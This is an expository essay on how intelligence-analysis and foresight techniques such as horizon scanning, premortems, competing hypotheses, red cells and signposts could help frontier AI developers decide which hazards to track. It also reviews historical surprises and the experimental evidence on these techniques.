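# Strategic Foresight and Intelligence-Analysis Techniques for Anticipating Technological Surprise

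## Technological surprise and the developer's choice of hazards

Technological surprise is harm or disadvantage from a technology, or from a use of one, that the people responsible had not prepared for. Armed forces and intelligence agencies try to avoid it with methods known as strategic foresight and structured analysis. In horizon scanning, for example, analysts regularly search many sources for early signs of change. In other methods, a small unit argues against its own agency's view, or a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face a similar problem, because they must decide, before any harm occurs, which dangers to test their models for. Governments have used such methods for decades, so these companies could learn from their experience.

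Specialists do not agree on a definition of technological surprise. The National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* (2009) describes a symposium whose participants found no standard definition and used four types from the US Defense Intelligence Agency: a scientific breakthrough, the unveiling of a rival's secret progress, progress that comes sooner than expected, and a new use for existing tools. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, keeps the four types and illustrates the last with the German invasion of France in 1940, when the Germans grouped and used their tanks in a new way. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, extend the concept beyond warfare. They call a technological surprise strategic when it unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions,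 alters a strategic domain and forces a major response. This definition does not require an enemy, so it also covers asbestos.

These accounts all focus on what people expected. Preparation is the broader test, because an organisation can expect a development and still be unready for it, as the United States was in 1957.

### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The launch stunned the American public, and the press blamed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for giving no warning. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, reviewed the declassified papers and found that US intelligence had given warnings. Analysts judged in a national estimate of December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in another of March 1957 that they could do it before the end of that year. The CIA's summary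 of the same papers also lists a June 1957 report that a launch was imminent.

The CIA kept President Eisenhower informed of all this. He also knew why it might matter, because a policy paper he approved in May 1955 said that the first nation to launch would gain considerable prestige. That autumn, shortly before the first of the two estimates, his administration chose the Navy's Vanguard project, which promised better instruments but would fly a year later than the Army's alternative. Eisenhower wanted to make the satellite look peaceful, keep military rockets out of Soviet sight, and avoid slowing the missile programme. In May 1956, after the first estimate had been written, he decided to continue with Vanguard because the White House had publicly announced a satellite and could not back out. Ryan and Keeley write in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in their conclusion,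 but dated estimates are hard to dispute. The damage to American prestige followed from a choice that Eisenhower kept to after the warnings had begun to reach him.

Langan Riekhof and Lin still count Sputnik as a surprise because a supposedly backward rival launched a satellite first. Both readings can be right, since they concern different people. The public had not expected the launch, while the White House had expected it but misjudged the damage it would do.

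### Three ways to be surprised

Sometimes nobody has thought of the danger. Until 1982 most biologists held that anything infectious must carry DNA or RNA, so the people in charge of food and blood safety had no reason to guard against an infectious protein. The discovery of such proteins, called prions, eventually forced them to change their procedures.

Sometimes a person has thought of a possibility, but decision-makers do not believe it. In his foreword to a study of Pearl Harbor, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", and then see no need to take the improbable seriously. The release of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 is a recent example. Langan Riekhof and Lin report that it shocked American policymakers but hardly surprised AI researchers, who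 could follow Chinese progress in published papers. Officials had assumed that China could not compete without the best chips, and they spoke too rarely with people who knew better.

Sometimes all the key decision-makers accept the danger but fail to respond adequately. Sputnik is one example. Another, which the National Academies retell from the historian Michael Handel, comes from Germany in the Second World War. The Germans knew that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would blind radar, and had tested something similar. They shut the programme down because they feared Britain would learn of it and build a countermeasure. Britain developed the foil anyway and used it against them.

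Real cases mix these forms. Schelling's list of the ways governments are surprised includes the contingency that occurs to no one, the one that everybody assumes somebody else is handling, and the alarm that has gone off so often that someone has disconnected it. The forms are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. A wider search may find a danger nobody had imagined, but it does not help with one already on file. The remedy for disbelief is some way of making people challenge their assumptions. When people accept that a danger exists but do not act on it, they usually lack authority, money or an agreed trigger for action.

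No one has a proper count of how common each is. The closest substitute is the judgment of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, which reviewed many surprises of the past century. In *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise*, John and Stein (2010) divide them into "known" surprises, where the evidence was clear but preparation fell short, and "surprising" ones, which were hidden among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. They conclude that the biggest failing in both groups was in deciding which possibilities to act on and how far, and that failure to imagine the event was a lesser one.

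### Signals, noise and the limits of reform

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the study that Schelling introduced, Roberta Wohlstetter called signs of an adversary's coming action "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading signs around them "noise." In *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate and Sokolski (2009) quote her finding that the United States missed the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant" material, even though it had the relevant material. Messages that later looked like plain warnings were ambiguous in December 1941, and a few counted against an attack on Hawaii. Her finding offers no easy cure, because an agency that collects more information gets more noise along with more signals.

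The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation can abolish intelligence failure. Evidence is ambiguous, so honest analysts waver, and the reforms that follow each disaster weaken over time. Leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and reforming the analysts' office cannot prevent this. The usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis or an official devil's advocate (someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view), either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

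Betts's notes describe two opposite errors in weighing raw reports against finished analysis. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials relied on the latest raw reports at the expense of considered analysis, which contributed to the failure. Before the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, people set aside raw warning signs because analysts had concluded that war was unlikely. A fixed rule to trust raw reports over finished analysis, or the reverse, would have helped in one case and hurt in the other.

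In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) takes up a paradox from Betts that researchers have studied ever since: major intelligence failures happen even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system beforehand.

Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, disputes this picture by examining successes as well as failures. His best-known comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. According to Air University's review of the book, Dahl found that analysts had information and presented it in both cases, and that the main difference was whether commanders were ready to listen. Across his cases, success came more from precise, tactical intelligence combined with receptive decision makers than from imagination.

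Dahl's evidence weakens the fatalism that people draw from Betts more than it weakens Betts's actual claim, because some organisations can have far fewer failures than others even if some failures will always occur. But precise tactical intelligence means details such as a place, a date or a named plot, and few such details exist for a technology that nobody has built yet. The point about receptive decision makers, on which Betts and Dahl nearly agree, applies more easily to technological surprise.

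### Why the record is hard to measure

Dahl's comparison points to a weakness in much of the literature, which starts from disasters. Judging an office that issues warnings requires four numbers. In an invented example, an office watches 200 possible dangers for ten years, and 10 of them occur.

| | The event happened | The event did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The office warned** | 8 hits | 32 false alarms | 40 |
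| **The office did not warn** | 2 misses | 158 correct silences | 160 |
| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

An inquiry into failures examines only the 2 misses, so its members cannot tell how many false alarms their recommendations would have caused. Suppose they find that in both cases a junior analyst had written a worried memo that nobody read, and they recommend acting on such memos. If junior analysts had also written worried memos about half of the 158 dangers that never materialized, acting on every memo would have caught 2 more events but raised 79 more false alarms.

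Simple accuracy is also a misleading measure. The office in the table was right 166 times out of 200, or 83 percent, but someone who never warned of anything would have been right 190 times, or 95 percent. Betts quotes a story about a man who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war that reached him, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

A second invented office watches the same 200 dangers and is more reluctant to speak. It scores 4 hits, 6 misses, 4 false alarms and 186 correct silences. It will face three times as many inquiries as the first office. Is it worse at its job? Signal detection theory, which the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) recommends to intelligence agencies, separates how well people can tell real dangers from false ones and how willing they are to raise the alarm. A standard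 measure of the first is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The first office has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 32/190, about 0.17. The second has 0.40 and about 0.02. Both come out at a d′ of roughly 1.8. On the assumptions behind the formula the two offices see equally well, and they differ in how much evidence they want before they speak. Which setting is better depends on what a miss costs compared with a false alarm.

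False alarms also damage credibility. The Israeli command rated an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October, but none came in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in front of his colleagues, and according to Betts's notes, he could no longer argue effectively with his intelligence officers when he was right.

For real agencies, even filling in the table is difficult. Correct silences can be counted only if someone lists the 200 candidates in advance. Secrecy hides many of the hits. The public may also put a case in the wrong cell, as it did with Sputnik. In another example, from the National Research Council, American agencies warned of Soviet instability throughout the last year of the Cold War and correctly predicted the coup attempt of August 1991, but the public remembers the United States being caught by surprise.

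A correct warning can also be recorded as a false alarm. If a government learns of a planned attack and visibly prepares, the attacker may call it off. Of the 32 false alarms in the table, 5 might be attacks that were called off because of the warning. The office would then deserve credit for 13 hits, but the table does not distinguish these cases from real false alarms.

Hindsight bias distorts what is left. Once people know an outcome, they tend to see it as more predictable than it was. Wohlstetter compared the historian of a surprise attack to a reader who turns to the last page of a detective story and then finds the clues easy to spot. The National Research Council describes a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues that reduced this bias. Physicians who knew the correct diagnosis first listed reasons why each of several others might have been right, and only then said what probability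 they would have given beforehand.

Official inquiries seldom impose that discipline on themselves. In *The Limits of Prediction*, an analyst's essay in the CIA's journal, Bobby W. (2019) complains that they leave the impression that a little more information or coordination would have produced the right answer. The essay also cites a 1983 panel's finding that the worst estimates had rested on a single expected outcome and showed a "prejudice toward continuity". But the panel had studied judgments made just before great changes, when forecasts of continuity were bound to look foolish, even though such forecasts are right on most questions in most years.

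### What a developer has to decide

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It may publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated threshold. A risk category with thresholds and required tests is a tracked hazard. A typical candidate is a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The developer may put some other categories on a watch list, which means it studies them but has not yet committed to thresholds.

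The tracked list has to be short because each entry takes a lot of work. It needs a threat model that describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where the AI would make a difference. It also needs tests of the relevant ability and people to run them on each new model. A hazard left off the list may get neither a threat model nor tests, and it can then stay off because, without tests, the developer has little evidence for adding it.

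This resembles the choice John and Stein describe for the Pentagon, which had no systematic way to decide which possible surprises to pursue hard, which to treat lightly and which to ignore for now. Their own study shows that a hazard can be left out for reasons unrelated to its size. They named space, cyber and nuclear threats as the known surprises of the day and wrote that they might have added biological threats, but left them out because the study concentrated on military operations.

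The table also applies to developers, because tracking a hazard is a kind of warning. If a tracked hazard never materialises, the effort looks wasted, though the safeguards may have prevented it. An untracked hazard that does harm is a miss. Developers have one advantage over Wohlstetter's analysts, which is that they can run experiments on the system they are worried about, but they still have to choose how much proof to require. Air University's reviewer notes that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while police and prosecutors often set it aside because they must build a case for court. A developer that required courtroom proof before tracking a hazard would track few false alarms, but would discover some dangers only after they had hurt people.

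Several kinds of evidence bear on whether foresight techniques would improve the choice. Experiments isolate a technique's effect by comparing people who use it with people who do not, though on tasks much smaller than a real decision. Reviews inside intelligence agencies describe the techniques in daily use but cover only what the agencies choose to examine and release. Scored forecasts can fill all four cells of the table if someone fixed the questions and grading rules beforehand. Case histories explain how a warning was passed on or stalled, but historians tend to pick disasters. Wargames and other exercises show how people decide under pressure in an invented situation. Company documents record which hazards developers say they track and why, and reports of AI incidents give a partial list of the harms that have occurred.

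## How the main foresight techniques work

The theory behind many of these techniques comes from Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who rewrote findings from cognitive psychology for intelligence analysts. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986. Heuer starts from the fact that people cannot weigh every piece of information afresh. An analyst builds a mental model, meaning a set of expectations about what causes what, and reads each new report through it. The analyst accepts reports that fit the model with little scrutiny, and tends to overlook or explain away those that do not fit rather than use them to re-examine the model.

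The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) cites an experiment that shows how strong this filter can be. In 1998 the psychologists Simons and Levin had someone start a conversation with each subject. While people carrying a door walked between the two, a different person took the first speaker's place. About half of the subjects did not notice. The handbook also gives a military example from 1940, when the British and French commands expected Germany's main attack to come in the north, through Belgium, as it had in the First World War. They deployed their forces accordingly and kept to that view despite signs to the contrary, but the main attack came through the Ardennes.

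More expertise does not solve the problem. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis in the mid-1990s, wrote in his foreword to Heuer's book that any veteran would remember forecasts that were wrong because of one false premise, despite solid expertise, valid logic and nearly unanimous support. Experts make this mistake as often as anyone else, and the damage can be worse because both they and others trust their judgment.

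Heuer did not expect training to remove the filter. He wanted analysts to be "self-conscious about their reasoning processes", which means writing their reasoning down so that they and their colleagues can challenge it. A structured analytic technique is a fixed, written procedure for doing this. The door experiment supports the theory's claim that people miss what they do not expect, but not its claim that a written procedure would help them see it.

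The standard American manual is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). The US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies reused much of the text in its *Red Team Handbook* (2012). Both manuals group the techniques by style, as diagnostic, contrarian or imaginative. A developer choosing hazards would do better to sort the techniques by whether they help people find new hazards, test existing beliefs or notice change.

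An invented case shows what each technique produces. A developer sells a personal AI agent that pays bills, moves savings and shops for its owner, and several million people use it. The agents all run on the same model and read the same news, and a member of the safety team worries that they will one day do the same thing in the same minute and jam the payment system. This could happen without an attacker. The prevailing view in the company is that payments are the banks' business and the hazard does not belong on the tracked list. The company must decide whether to track the hazard, put it on the watch list or drop it.

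### Finding new hazards

Horizon scanning, the regular search for early signs of change, is meant to correct narrow attention, since most people read only what others in their field read. The British government's manual for officials, the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), sets out five steps once the team has agreed on a question:

1. Recruit a group of scanners from different backgrounds, no more than ten at first.
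2. Choose sources outside the organisation's usual reading, such as trade journals, researchers' social media posts, foreign newspapers and other organisations' scans.
3. Have each scanner write about one page a week on a single sign of change: what it is, how it bears on the question and why it might matter. Ten scanners produce 60 pages in six weeks.
4. Hold a workshop to group the pages by theme and score each theme from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood.
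5. Write a short report on four to eight of the themes.

The official form for a single scan, *Horizon Scanning* (2024), also has boxes for how certain the outcome is and how soon the effects would arrive. In the payments case, one scanner might find a consumer forum where thousands of people share an instruction telling their agents to move money each morning to whichever account pays the most interest. Another might report that three competing assistants run on the same underlying model. A third might notice that instant payments now run all night, when banks have few staff on duty.

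The scoring step is the weak point. The team will probably give synchronised agents a 5 for impact and a 1 for likelihood, because nobody has seen it happen. The manual's grid rates that combination a "medium to low" risk. But the 1 may reflect only how strange the idea sounds, since people confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable, as Schelling described. The Government Office for Science partly guards against this by advising that the final report also cover unlikely developments with a high impact. It also warns scanners against concentrating on one kind of change, such as technology, and recommends counting the pages in each category, advice that an AI company would need more than most.

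Scanners search outside the organisation, but sometimes a colleague already knows about a danger and has not mentioned it. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to bring out such concerns. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) argues that many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice their doubts during planning. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one new reason until the list is complete. Afterwards, the manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

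The past tense matters because it makes criticism part of the assignment. When a leader asks what might go wrong, anyone who answers is criticising colleagues' work. When the leader instead asks the team to assume the project has already failed and explain why, a good answer makes the speaker look clever rather than disloyal. Klein describes a session about software for military air planners in which a team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The story illustrates the mechanism, but Klein reports only sessions that uncovered something.

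In the payments case, the plan is to leave the hazard off the tracked list for a year. The leader says that the year has passed, that payments stopped for a day, and that the company's agents were part of the cause. One engineer writes that an update made all the agents retry failed payments after the same delay, so each wave of retries caused more failures. Another writes that the people who could see the traffic worked in the product team and didn't know that anyone in safety cared. A third writes that no one at the company knew whom to call at the central bank. The company could add the mechanism in the first reason directly to a threat model. The other two problems would make almost any incident worse, so the company could fix them without deciding whether to track the payments hazard.

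"What If?" analysis applies the same idea to an event in the outside world. Analysts assume the event has happened and work backwards, stage by stage, to explain how. They stop arguing about whether it could happen, and the stages they write down can later serve as warning signs.

### Testing beliefs already held

In a key assumptions check, analysts list the beliefs a judgment rests on and ask what would make each one false. Agencies had reason to adopt it because an official commission concluded that before the Iraq war, American analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". RAND, an American research organisation, quoted this finding in a 2008 study of analysts' methods.

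The check has four steps, which the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies expects to take an hour or two. First, the analysts write down the current judgment where everyone can see it. Next, they list every premise, stated or unstated, that people accept as true in reaching it. They then challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. Finally, they keep only the premises that must be true for the judgment to hold, and note what information would undermine each one. For a fast-moving technology, the manual's most useful prompt is whether an assumption could have been true in the past but is less so now.

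The payments team starts from the judgment that the banks will cope. Three premises survive the cut:

- **A person approves every payment.** This was true of the first version of the agent. The company has since let users switch approval off, and nobody in safety has asked how many did.
- **Agents behave differently because their owners do.** This is plausible for shopping but doubtful if a rumour spreads that a bank is failing.
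- **Banks would automatically slow a sudden surge.** Nobody in the room knows whether this is so, and it becomes a question to put to a bank.

People are unaware of their most dangerous assumptions, so a team that lists its own assumptions is likely to miss them. An outsider who keeps asking naive questions may help more than another careful reading by the team.

When something has already happened and its cause is unclear, analysts can use the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer devised. It addresses the habit of settling on the first explanation that seems good enough and then gathering evidence for it. That evidence often fits rival explanations equally well.

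A small team first lists all the reasonable explanations and writes them across the top of a matrix, with the significant evidence down the side. The members mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, or as not applicable. Then they try to knock explanations out. The best one is the one with the least evidence against it, however much the others have in their favour. Suppose that instant payments in one country slow to a crawl for 40 minutes:

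| Evidence | Agents acting alike | Fault at one bank | Month-end rush by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments slowed at six banks at once | consistent | inconsistent | consistent |
| It was the last working day of the month | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Most failed payments were tried again exactly 30 seconds later | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |
| Customers without agents also had delays | consistent | consistent | consistent |
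| **Items against** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

The date fits all three explanations, so it cannot help the team choose between them, although a hurried analyst would take it as support for the month-end rush. The matrix narrowly favours the agents. The team should next check how far that result depends on a few items of evidence. If five of the six banks turn out to route their payments through the sixth, a fault at one bank could explain everything, and that explanation would be as well supported as the agents. The team should also ask what evidence is missing. If agents caused the slowdown, the developer's own logs should show a burst of payment instructions in those minutes, so the team would learn more from checking them than from spending another hour on the matrix.

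The matrix works best when people take at least two explanations seriously. If everybody has agreed too early, a manager can appoint a devil's advocate, who has to argue the other side even if he or she shares the general view. In the Army school's version, the advocate states the opposite of the accepted view and builds the best possible case for it, first from evidence that colleagues had but disregarded, and then from new evidence. The advocate also attacks the faulty reasons and unspoken assumptions in the original argument.

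At the payments company, the advocate has to argue that the hazard belongs on the tracked list. The strongest argument is that the developer can study the agents' behaviour before release, while banks see it only afterwards. The advocate also proposes giving 10,000 copies of the agent the same false report about a bank and counting how many try to move money within a minute. The result would be useful whoever wins the argument. The technique's usual weakness is that everyone knows the advocate was told to disagree, so colleagues can listen politely and change nothing.

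A red cell is a small unit assigned to produce alternative analysis that challenges the prevailing view. The term can be confusing because the UK Ministry of Defence reserves it for a group that takes on the viewpoint of an adversary or another important party, and calls a group that challenges an organisation's plans a red team. A red cell's most distinctive task is to play another party. Its members collect what they know about that party's aims, information and constraints, ask what they would do in its position, and write the plan it might write. This is meant to correct mirror-imaging, the assumption that other people will reason and behave as one would oneself.

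The payments hazard has no obvious enemy, so the cell tries several roles. As a fraudster, its members plan to plant a false story about a failing bank on websites that agents read, and to profit from the panic. As the treasurer of a medium-sized bank, they decide to block all transfers by agents at the first sign of trouble, which would send the agents to other banks and spread the problem. The exercise can also turn up new hazards. The safety team had pictured an accident, but the cell has found how someone could cause it deliberately and how a sensible defence could make things worse.

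### Noticing change

If the company puts the hazard on its watch list, it then needs a way to tell when its judgment is out of date. A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that should change a judgment or trigger an action if it occurs. Without signposts, people tend to fit each small change into their old picture without ever having to reconsider it.

The analysts take each competing scenario and list the events they would expect to see if it were emerging. They review the list at regular intervals and revise their view as events occur. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies suggests also listing signs that each scenario is not emerging. It adds that when colleagues are sharply divided, agreeing on a list of signs makes the argument less about personalities.

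For the payments hazard, one signpost might be two banks reporting, within the same three months, that agents' transfers bunched into a single minute. Another might be a central bank limiting automated transfers. The team might add to the opposite list a test in which copies of the agent receive the same bad news and react at widely different times.

How far should the banks' reports move the team's judgment? Suppose the team starts with a 5 percent probability that the hazard is forming. If it is, they think there is a 60 percent chance of seeing the reports. If it is not, the chance is still 10 percent, because paydays bunch transfers too. Now imagine 1,000 situations like this one. The hazard is forming in 50 of them, and the sign appears in 30 of those. It is not forming in the other 950, and the sign appears in 95 of those. The sign has appeared 125 times in all, and the hazard is real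 in 30 of them, or 24 percent. Written as a formula, this is Bayes' theorem:

P(forming | sign) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 0.24

The probability has risen almost fivefold, but the odds are still three to one that nothing is forming. If the sign does not appear, the probability instead falls to about 2 percent.

The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the 60 and the 10. If the team would see the reports half the time even without the hazard, seeing them would raise the probability only from 5 to 6 percent. The manual advises comparing scenarios by the number of indicators that have changed, but a count gives a strong sign and a nearly worthless one the same weight. A second sign as strong as the first would raise the probability from 24 to about 65 percent, but only if the two were independent. If one software update had caused both, the second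 would add very little.

All three inputs are guesses, but a colleague who thinks the 10 should be 30 can say so before the sign appears, when nobody yet has a result to defend. The company should also decide in advance how it will respond, for instance by starting to track the hazard at 20 percent. Otherwise, people who already doubted the hazard will find a reason to discount the sign, as Heuer's theory predicts.

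### Overcorrection and noise

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, object to the theory behind many of these techniques. They argue that biases come in opposite pairs, such as overconfidence and underconfidence, or clinging to an old view and dropping it too quickly. A technique aimed at one error may push people into the other, and the designers provided no way to tell when the correction has gone far enough.

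In the payments case, the premortem, the devil's advocate and the red cell all produced reasons to think the hazard was real, and none was designed to produce reasons against it. Over a week, a team could raise its estimate of the probability that the hazard was real from 5 to 30 percent without learning any new facts about payments. In signal detection terms, its members would have become readier to raise the alarm but no better at telling real dangers from false ones. A developer can track only a few hazards, and it might fill its list with the ones that made the best stories. Devil's advocacy is in principle an exception, because the advocate argues against whatever the consensus is. At a company already worried about payments, the advocate would have argued for leaving the hazard off the list.

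Their second argument concerns noise, the tendency to give different answers to the same question on different days, whereas bias is error in a consistent direction. Many of the techniques break a large judgment into small ones, assuming the small ones will be more consistent, but each small judgment also adds another chance for inconsistency. The matrix above has 12 cells. If an analyst would mark each cell the same way again nine times out of ten, and the cells are independent, the chance of reproducing the whole matrix is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28 percent. The leading explanation is ahead by only one item, so a change in one cell could erase its lead.

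Splitting a judgment into many smaller ones can also reduce noise, because their errors may cancel out when combined. Chang and colleagues suspect that the harm outweighs the benefit, but they mainly object that agencies adopted the techniques without finding out whether it does.

Defenders tend to emphasize benefits other than accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, allows that gains in accuracy may be modest or depend on the setting, and says the main benefit is reasoning that others can inspect and defend. A structured assessment leaves a record that reviewers can return to as events develop, as they do in Britain's Cabinet Office, and analysts can learn from the feedback. He draws on Tetlock, one of the four critics, for the point about feedback.

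This is a good answer to the charge of noise, because colleagues can find and dispute a doubtful cell in a matrix, which they cannot do with a hunch, but it works only if somebody goes back to the record. Gustafson also claims that the discipline lowers the risk of catastrophic misjudgment. A tidy record cannot establish this, because it is a claim about accuracy in the cases where accuracy matters most.

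Both sides want analysts to get feedback. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that bringing the techniques into line with forecasting methods would improve judgments about the future. An easy first step for a developer would be to have each participant write down a probability before and after every exercise. If the probabilities rose after every premortem, whatever the subject, but the feared events occurred no more often than participants had first estimated, the developer would have found the overcorrection that Chang and colleagues describe. Seeing this pattern would take dozens of questions that resolve within months, because a single hazard that never occurs can't show whether the higher estimate was wrong.

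## Experiments testing the techniques

Psychologists have run controlled experiments on premortems, the analysis of competing hypotheses and devil's advocacy. Very few of these experiments measured whether people found more real dangers. Most measured something easier, such as how confident people felt or whether their probabilities added up to 100%. A technique can do well on those measures without helping anyone choose which hazards to focus on.

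### Premortems, confidence and action

The best-known number about premortems comes from an experiment that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened listed about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. When Klein presented the premortem in 2007, he wrote that this kind of thinking raises "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 percent. But *The premortem*, a chapter reviewing the research, points out that the 1989 team did not assess the quality of the reasons. The extra reasons could have been worthless. At least one college textbook now repeats the 30 percent as a gain in ability.

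In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu, each using one of five methods. According to *The premortem*, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. After all the students had proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who judged a university's plan for handling a security breach. Premortems lowered their confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task did. In a further test with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

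Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Each experiment used a single plan, and nobody carried it out to see whether it worked. A technique that lowered people's confidence in every plan, sound or flawed, would have produced the same results, which is the overcorrection Chang and colleagues warned about. A better experiment would give some people a sound plan and others a flawed one, and check whether the premortem lowered confidence more in the flawed one.

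*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) also looked at what people did after a premortem. It reports four online studies with 2,345 people, of whom 937 predicted basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions, 615 set themselves a health goal and 85 solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad outcome and listed reasons for it, while others imagined a good one, imagined an outcome without being told which kind, or skipped the exercise. The premortem lowered confidence, most clearly in comparison with imagining success. It also led people to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. When people then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction, the groups did not differ.

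That shift of blame would matter in the hypothetical payments case, because a team might attribute the imagined breakdown to a false rumour or a weak bank and never mention its own faulty update. However, the people in these studies each worked alone to explain their own failures. In a team, a colleague may point out a fault that the person responsible would rather not mention, but Gandhi and her co-authors did not test this.

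Teams can also identify problems in a premortem without changing their plan much. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed 68 people in ten teams early in a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among the main worries, yet few teams scaled back their designs. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether teams would have cut even less after an ordinary meeting. A favourable review of 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, by the US energy contractors' group EFCOG, is weaker evidence for the same reason.

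The best evidence that a premortem can change results comes from army cadets at Michigan Technological University. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 of them worked in small teams on six field challenges. Each team checked its plans with a shortened premortem in half of the challenges and with its usual method in the other half. With the premortem, the cadets made better plans and fewer errors, got stuck on one approach less often, and took no longer to finish the course. Because the cadets carried out their plans, the researchers could count mistakes instead of asking them how they felt.

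Later experiments at the university compared the premortem with a more similar method, in which people imagine the worst case. Among 72 people checking their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. Among 82 people given a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. The premortem may therefore help most when people know little about the plan, but the count again doesn't measure the quality of the reasons.

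### Competing hypotheses

The most informative test of the analysis of competing hypotheses used 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience and were about to take a training course. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn the technique and then use it on a puzzle. The other half worked on the puzzle however they liked and learned the technique afterwards.

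In the puzzle, the analysts estimated the probability that a detainee from an imaginary region belonged to each of its four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language, and which of those traits the detainee had. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives the correct probabilities as 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

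| Average result | Told to use the technique | Free to use any method | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% | 100% |
| Error per probability | 26 points | 21 points | 0 points |
| Agreement with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Agreement with the true usefulness of each trait | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

The analysts who used the technique made larger errors, but the difference could be due to chance. The technique's effect could plausibly range from reducing the error by 2 points to increasing it by 11. A large gain in accuracy on this sort of task is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not establish that the technique does harm.

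Trained analysts were much better at recognising which traits helped to tell the tribes apart, but this did not improve their accuracy. Among the untrained analysts, however, those who recognised the useful traits also made smaller errors. The researchers suspect that the scoring rule explains this, because it counts only evidence against each explanation and grades that evidence coarsely. An analyst may therefore know that a clue is powerful but be unable to give it proper weight.

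The two groups' methods also overlapped. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written working from this trial and found that trained analysts did not follow all the steps. Most took supporting evidence into account, contrary to the technique's rule, and 80 percent of the untrained analysts drew up a matrix without being asked. The trial tested the effect of training people and telling them to use the technique, as agencies do. A group that followed every step might have done better or worse. The probabilities and the written working were published separately, a year apart, but come from the same trial.

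Defenders of the technique can object that real evidence rarely comes as exact percentages. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases with vaguer evidence. Each case concerned a graffiti suspect who was either a gang member or a street artist. Participants saw a background check that used words such as "likely", and claims by two informants with ratings for reliability and credibility. The cases had no correct answer, so the researchers tested for consistency, for example whether participants gave matching answers to two cases that differed only in which label went with which evidence. The group using the technique did no better on any of the tests. Its members also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither explanation as support for the explanation it mentioned. But these participants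 were not analysts, and they learned the technique from one slide and instructions along the way.

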